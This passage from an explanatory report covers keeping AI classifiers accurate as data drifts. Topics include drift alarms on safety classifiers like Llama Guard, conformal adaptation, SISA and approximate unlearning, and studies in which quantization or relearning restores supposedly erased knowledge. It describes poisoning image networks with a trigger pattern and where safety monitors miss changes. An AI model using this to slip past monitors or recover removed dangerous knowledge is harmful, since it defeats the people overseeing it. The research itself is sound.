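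Leong cautions that this guarantee is unproven when the monitor reuses the same reference scores, and that it wouldn't cover streams longer than 50 prompts anyway. The monitor raised false alarms in 0% to 1% of the test streams, but those streams consisted of the same 500 scores that served as the reference, so real traffic could produce more false alarms.

### Delays and missed changes

Leong tested the KS monitor in 800 simulations. Each began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English. The monitor raised an alarm at some point in every simulation, but in 106 of them it did so before the prompts changed or also raised an alarm in a control stream where they never changed. The remaining 694 (86.8%) counted as correct detections.

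With a window of 100, the average delay was about 40 prompts. Detecting paraphrased prompts took 28 prompts with DeBERTa, a small text classifier, and 86 with ShieldGemma. The longest delay was 94 prompts, for Llama Guard with Singlish.

These delays are short, but the stream's change from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones was easy to detect. Even a perfect classifier would have given very different scores and set off the alarm. As Leong acknowledges, such an alarm doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate.

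Smaller changes were harder to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the KS monitor detected a change at least 80% of the time only if one prompt in five was of the new kind. When 12% were, it detected 55% of the changes, after about 1,400 prompts. Two older methods that add up small deviations could detect a change when only 4% of prompts were of the new kind, after about 930 prompts, but the scores in this simulation were artificial.

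When Leong added creative writing, computer code and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold using this broader mix lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Shire and Kim applied a KS test to the kind of change Leong left out, comparing the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after real model updates. The test flagged more of the damaging updates than their own check did, but it also flagged 46% of the updates that did no damage. It reacts to any change in the scores, even one too far from the threshold to affect a decision.

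### Conformal adaptation and its assumptions

After an alarm, Leong's system is meant to keep errors to 10% without new labels. It uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single answer with the set of plausible answers. For each prompt in a labelled collection, the system calculates 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave the correct label. It then finds a cut-off that 90% of the results don't exceed.

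Suppose the cut-off is 0.6. If the classifier gives a new prompt an 80% chance of being harmful, "harmful" gets a value of 0.2 and "harmless" a value of 0.8, so only "harmful" stays in the set. At 50%, both labels stay in, and the system abstains so that a person can decide. About 90% of the sets will contain the correct label if the new prompts come from the same source as the labelled ones.

*Conformal adaptation* recalculates the cut-off when the prompts have changed. It gives more weight to the labelled prompts that most resemble the new ones, using another model trained to distinguish old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. This works only if enough of the labelled prompts resemble the new ones and the weights are accurate. It also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of prompts has changed but the way a given prompt should be labelled has not.

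The weighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings each contained at least 768 numbers, but Leong had only a few hundred prompts, so the extra model could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every old prompt as unlike the new ones and gave them all the same minimum weight, which left the cut-off almost unchanged. In the one type of change where Leong measured the result, compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised the share of sets with the correct label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

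Leong did not measure how often these sets contained both labels. A system that always returned both would include the correct one every time but be useless as a filter. The test also violated the method's assumptions, because the labelled prompts were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

Updating the language model breaks the assumption of covariate shift, because the same features no longer indicate the same risk. In the two-number example, (6, 4) represented a threat before the update and a film review afterwards. Conformal adaptation would wrongly give the old threat more weight because the new review resembles it. Running the old labelled texts through the new model avoids this mistake, because the threat then moves to (4, 6) and keeps its label.

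## Retraining, unlearning and the return of what was removed

Old labelled examples are enough to repair a safety probe, but not a bank's fraud model that wrongly treats having two addresses as a sign of fraud. The bank's old records were accurate at the time, but a model trained on them learns a link that no longer holds. The bank can retrain the model without those records, give recent records more weight, fine-tune the model on corrected examples, or try to make it unlearn the link.

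Retraining from scratch without the old records is the surest method, since a model can't learn from records it never receives. It also takes the most computation and discards everything else in those records, such as examples of rare frauds that still work the same way.

Weighting keeps the old records but makes them count for less. In the earlier example, 40 of the 436 purchases with the delivery-address sign used to be fraudulent, and now 40 of 4,000 are. Suppose the bank trains on four old quarters and one new one. With equal weights, the sign appears in 5,744 purchases, of which 200 are fraudulent, so the model estimates a risk of 3.5%. If a record's weight halves for each quarter of its age, the estimate falls to 1.8%. The true risk is now 1%, so the model still overstates it, but by much less.

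Fine-tuning the existing model, for instance on recent honest purchases with two addresses, is quick and takes little compute. But it can damage other things the model has learned, and the old link may remain in the model even after its behaviour changes. Unlearning aims for the same result as retraining, without the time and compute retraining takes.

Whichever method the bank chooses, it needs recent purchases with correct labels. Neither a shift detector like Toronto's nor manual overrides like those at American Express can supply them.

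### Exact unlearning with ten models

Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2019), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues sought to remove the influence of a person's records from trained models as well, with a guarantee that none remains. To meet their standard, a procedure must produce the same possible models, with the same probabilities, as training without those records. Researchers call methods that meet this standard exact.

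SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, divides the training data into portions and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange between the models. For each new case, the system uses the prediction that most of the models make. When someone asks for their records to be deleted, the company retrains only the model whose portion contained them.

Suppose a bank divides a million purchases at random into ten portions of 100,000 and trains a separate model on each. Removing records from one portion means retraining one model on just under 100,000 purchases, about a tenth of the work of starting over. But the saving shrinks quickly as the number of deletions grows. If the bank handles K deletions together, they affect on average 1 − 0.9^K of the portions, which is 65% for ten deletions and 96% for thirty. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage lasts only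 up to about three deletions per portion.

Now suppose the bank wants to remove an outdated year with 100,000 purchases. About 10,000 of them are in each portion, so it has to retrain all ten models on about 90,000 purchases each. That makes 900,000 in total, the same number it would need to train a single new model, so SISA doesn't reduce the amount of retraining.

If the bank had divided its purchases by year, it could delete the outdated year's model without retraining anything. It could also test each model on recent purchases to find the outdated ones. However, each model would be trained on only one year of purchases. Only one model in ten would detect a fraud that first appeared this year, and the other nine could outvote it. In a lockdown, nine models would keep flagging large first grocery orders as suspicious, even if the newest one had learned not to. The bank could drop the nine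 older models, but it would then depend on a tenth of its data.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related method, which puts the records people are most likely to delete into a few small portions. It lowered accuracy on pictures of house numbers from 95.7% to 94.4%. A bank that divides its data by year might lose more accuracy, because shopping differs between years, while the pictures presumably differed little between portions.

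Small portions reduce accuracy more when the task is difficult. With 20 portions, SISA removed 8 records from a set of 250,000 shopping histories 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, removing 39 records was only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and the share of photographs for which the right category was among the model's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on public images can recover much of such a loss.

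SISA also saves time within each portion by adding the data in slices and storing a copy of the model before each new slice. To remove a record, the company goes back to the last copy made before that record was added. If the slices are in date order, this works well for removing last month's data. But a stale prior usually comes from the oldest data, and every later copy builds on that data. The method also doesn't suit decision trees, which have to be rebuilt when data is added. Several of the hospital and fraud models described earlier consist of decision trees.

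### Approximate unlearning of old data

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of an existing model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never trained on certain data. It is faster than retraining but doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone. Most of this research concerns privacy or dangerous knowledge, but Woźniak, Klonowski and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning-based sliding window for continual learning under concept drift*, apply it to outdated data. They believe they are the first to do so.

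Engineers usually handle data that arrives in batches with a sliding window. Each time a new batch arrives, they train a new model from scratch on the latest batches, say the last ten. Woźniak and colleagues instead keep the existing model. They estimate how its weights would have differed without the oldest batch, adjust them to match, and then train on the newest batch. This took about 2 seconds per batch, compared with more than 6 for retraining.

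They tested both approaches on streams of images that changed suddenly, and counted how many batches each model needed to recover:

| Change | Retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Clear digits become noisy | 17.0 | 6.3 |
| Noisy digits become clear | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Clothing labels change | 10.3 | 13.0 |
| Clothing labels change in the opposite direction | 13.3 | 47.0 |

In the first two rows, the pictures of digits changed but their correct labels did not. In the other two, the researchers changed which types of clothing counted as fashionable, so the same picture needed a different label. An outdated link between a sign and a danger is much more like the clothing test, where unlearning recovered more slowly both times.

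Errors from the approximation also build up. Woźniak and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss of performance, but that limit grows with the square of the number of batches in the window, and they recommend occasional retraining from scratch. Their proof assumes a simple loss function with a single lowest point, which the neural network in their experiments doesn't have.

### Unlearning in language models

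Retraining a large language model from scratch to remove a few topics would be extremely expensive, so researchers mostly use approximate methods. A common one, gradient difference, trains the model further to minimise this quantity:

loss = −(error on text to forget) + α × (error on text to keep)

The minus sign means the model is rewarded for predicting the unwanted text badly. The second term penalises it for getting worse at everything else, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or disrupt its internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted subject.

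Unlearning also has to protect the knowledge the model should keep. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) left out this protection in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, the model scored zero on both the knowledge it was supposed to lose and the related knowledge it was supposed to keep. But protecting the rest of the model also means changing its weights as little as possible, which makes the forgetting fragile.

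### When only some of the bad data is known

A bank can find every purchase from an outdated year by its date, but a social network may not know which old labels came from reviewers who were applying an outdated rule, and text from the web often has no reliable date. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to remove the effect of bad training data when engineers have identified only some of it. Corrective unlearning succeeds when the model gives correct answers, because its goal is to fix errors rather than protect privacy.

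Goel and colleagues added a small white pattern to the corner of 500 training pictures, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same wrong label. The network learned to associate the pattern with that label. The researchers then gave each unlearning method only some of the altered pictures to remove.

Retraining without the known bad pictures didn't help if fewer than 80% of the bad pictures had been found. Even 100 or so remaining pictures were enough for the network to learn the link again. One approximate method, selective synaptic dampening, worked when only 10% of the bad pictures had been found. It weakens the weights that matter much more for the known bad examples than for the rest of the data. But it lowered accuracy on other pictures by about nine percentage points in one dataset and three in another.

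The same method failed completely in a second test, in which the researchers had swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They found that a few weights were unusually important for the white pattern, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly across the network. A stale prior tied to a single word might therefore be easier to remove than one that affects the whole boundary between allowed and forbidden posts, although the researchers tested neither.

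Later methods are designed to work with less information. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes a correction that requires only a sample of corrupted examples, not the original training data. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) adds new capacity to the network, steers the effect of the bad data into it and then switches off that added capacity. According to the paper, this is the first method to perform strongly on different kinds of corruption, whether engineers have found much of it or little. However, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known.

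Stale data is easier to handle than tampered data in one respect. Old purchases were labelled correctly, so engineers only need to work out which ones no longer represent current customers.

### Facts that came back

Two studies from 2024 showed that a language model can stop giving an answer without losing the information behind it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used sets of facts that are hard to guess from each other, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, then retrained the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest.

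After unlearning, retraining the model on 628 of the facts improved its accuracy on the other 157, which shouldn't have happened if the facts had been erased. On three sets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, the model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that a model that hadn't undergone unlearning reached after the same retraining. Most of the information had evidently been hidden rather than removed.

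The result was different for made-up birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a separate, later round of training. After two of the three unlearning methods, the model recovered less than 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31% at most after the same practice, so this was close to guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that later training makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, an association from safety training might be easier to remove than one from the original training text, but they tested only one set of such facts.

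Zhang and colleagues found that quantization, which stores weights less precisely, could bring removed knowledge back without any further training. With the four unlearning methods that protected the model's other abilities, the model retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after quantization to 4 bits.

One unlearning method lowered a model's score for reproducing the Harry Potter books word for word from 99.8 to 13.0, close to the 14.3 of a model never trained on them. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits raised its score to 75.6. The original model scored 85.3 at the same precision, so quantization had undone nearly all the forgetting.

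Quantization can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to a multiple of 25. If unlearning changed a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the steps are only about 1.6, so the two values round to 29.7 and 32.8 and remain distinct. This explains why 8-bit quantization made little difference in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues got better results by making larger changes to the most relevant parts of the model, but one version then scored almost zero on tests of truthfulness and factual knowledge.

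### Attempts to make forgetting last

By 2026, several methods produced unlearning that survived 4-bit quantization much better. The method in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in a small set of added weights, which engineers merge into the model before quantization. After unlearning with the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a 4-bit model scored 0.87 for reproducing Harry Potter, compared with 94.02 for an untreated one. On news articles, the treated model scored 5.79 and the untreated one 46.40.

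The weakness is still common. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (September 2026) reports that 4-bit quantization generally leaves more of the unwanted material than 8-bit does. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the weakness to forgetting that depends on very exact weight values. The proposed remedy is to look for weights that can shift slightly without bringing the knowledge back.

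It has been harder to stop further training from restoring what was removed. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information. A few steps of fine-tuning undid this, so correct answers don't show that the information is gone from the weights. Training a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate an unlearned model worked better. The new network learned the wanted behaviour without the unwanted abilities. They also developed a version that starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model.

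Researchers disagree about another approach, sharpness-aware training, which tries to make forgetting survive small changes to the weights. The July 2026 survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites a result in which the approach matched a much more resource-intensive safeguard. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that its benefits were inconsistent and that it often made the model less useful. This second comparison covers several settings, so it probably deserves more weight, although the paper also promotes its own method. That method reduced how much knowledge came back on all three of the paper's test sets, but didn't stop it entirely.

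Most of these tests simulate an attacker who wants to recover the removed knowledge. Attackers are unlikely to want a bank's model to distrust honest customers again, so accidental returns matter more for a stale prior. Quantization and further training for an unrelated purpose are everyday ways this happens. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studies how forgotten information comes back when developers train a model on harmless text, and identifies syntax as an overlooked cause. If syntax is a cause, checking that new training text avoids the forgotten subject would not be enough to prevent its return.

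### Removing a link instead of a fact

A learned link between a sign and a danger may behave differently from a fact. Deeb and Roger's test depends on facts that can't be inferred from one another. But thousands of purchases can all teach a model the same link between two addresses and fraud, so retraining on some of them would teach it again whether or not it had survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger acknowledge a similar limit for general abilities such as coding.

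Unlearning dangerous knowledge also has a different goal from correcting an outdated prior. It is meant to leave a model unable to explain how to make a weapon, for example. Removing what a sepsis model learned about fever would not repair it, because doctors still need a correct estimate for patients with fever.

The most direct evidence comes from image recognition. Lu and Ji (2026), in *Association Restoration Test*, examined networks that had learned misleading links, including one between date stamps and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They created this link by adding date stamps to melanoma pictures more often than to others. The link was false from the start rather than outdated, but a network that relies on it makes the same kind of error as one with an outdated prior.

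Their test looks for links that a network has stopped using but could use again. The network represents each picture as a list of 2,048 numbers. Among pictures with the same correct label, the researchers find the direction in which those with the misleading sign differ from those without it. They exaggerate each picture's position along that direction and classify the result with the network's unchanged final layer. If that layer no longer relies on the sign, its answers should change little.

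In one dataset, 10,000 pictures showed small dogs indoors and 10,000 showed big dogs outdoors, with only 500 of small dogs outdoors and 500 of big dogs indoors. The table gives the accuracy for the worst of these four combinations, before and after the researchers exaggerated the background. The last column is calculated from the drops the researchers report.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
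| Ordinary training | 33.4% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on balanced groups | 77.4% | 75.2% |
| Training that favours the worst group (GroupDRO) | 85.6% | 74.8% |
| Unlearning (adapted NegGrad+) | 70.6% | 34.4% |
| Unlearning (adapted SalUn) | 68.0% | 23.6% |

Both unlearning methods appeared to roughly double accuracy, but most of the improvement disappeared in the test. Exaggerating random directions had almost no effect, so the result doesn't just reflect general damage to the network. With the date stamps, balanced retraining was again largely stable, while an adapted version of selective synaptic dampening, the method that removed the white pattern in Goel and colleagues' experiment, lost 17.9 points.

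Balanced retraining was not always the most accurate method before the test. On pictures of birds, its accuracy for the worst group was only 50.3%, compared with 81.3% for retraining just the final layer. The background remained easy to read from the network's internal numbers after nearly every repair. A network can contain information about a sign without relying on it, so finding that information doesn't prove that the repair has failed.

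Lu and Ji deliberately exaggerated the sign, using each picture's correct label. Their results show that the link was still usable, but not that it would come back by itself in a deployed model. They did not test quantization or further training for another purpose, which are the more likely causes of an accidental return.

Unlearning can also weaken the wrong association. *Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (2026) reports that networks meant to forget a whole class, such as waterbirds, mainly stopped relying on a shortcut, such as a watery background, and kept much of what they had learned about the birds themselves.

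Similar tests on fraud models, abuse filters or language models are hard to find, if any exist. The lack of tests hardly matters for many fraud and hospital models, because they are small enough to retrain, but it does matter for a language model's assumptions about who asks for exploit code. OpenAI trained a version of its model that completes most such requests, but that doesn't show whether the old assumptions were removed or only covered up.

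### Old threats that return

A pattern that is useless today may be useful again next year. Researchers call a pattern that disappears and later returns a *recurring concept*. Some recur on a schedule, such as Sunday shopping or the flu season. Others return when an attacker chooses, such as old frauds that criminals occasionally retry.

Every method of forgetting old data makes a model weaker against attacks that return. A sliding window of one year contains no examples of an attack last seen two years ago. Weighting keeps those examples, but if the weight halves every three months, a two-year-old record counts 1/256 as much as a new one. Five hundred confirmed frauds from two years ago then have about as much influence as two recent ones. If criminals wait long enough before reusing a method, the bank may have to learn it again from new victims.

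The bank can avoid some of this by storing the old model before replacing it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that engineers can't recover an earlier model after an update unless they saved a copy. At the 2019 cloud prices quoted in their paper, storing one gigabyte for a year cost less than a dollar, about as much as a few hours on the cheapest rented graphics processor.

The bank can run the stored model alongside the current one without acting on its output. Suppose the stored model normally flags 5 purchases a week as fraud that the current model approves, and one week it flags 40. An old attack has probably returned, and the bank can bring back the old model or retrain the current one on the old examples. Because the current model approved these purchases, the bank will learn after the usual delay which ones were fraudulent.

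Letting both models decline purchases all the time would be safer against old attacks but would bring back the old false alarms. If each model wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases, with little overlap, the two together wrongly flag nearly 2% of them. The bank could limit the false alarms by using the stored model only for the kind of attack that has returned.

A stored model also goes out of date in other ways. It will lack data on new shops or payment methods, and a hospital's old model may make errors on results from a newer blood test. A stored safety probe may be useless after an update to the language model. The old labelled examples are therefore worth keeping too, so that engineers can train a new model on them in the current format. Engineers can also add past attacks to the fixed set of test cases they run after every update, and then decide whether a drop in detection is acceptable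 before anyone exploits it.

Privacy law limits how much a company can keep. A stored model may still reflect records that a customer has since asked the company to erase. A bank that uses SISA to honour such requests would also have to remove those records from its stored models or delete the models.
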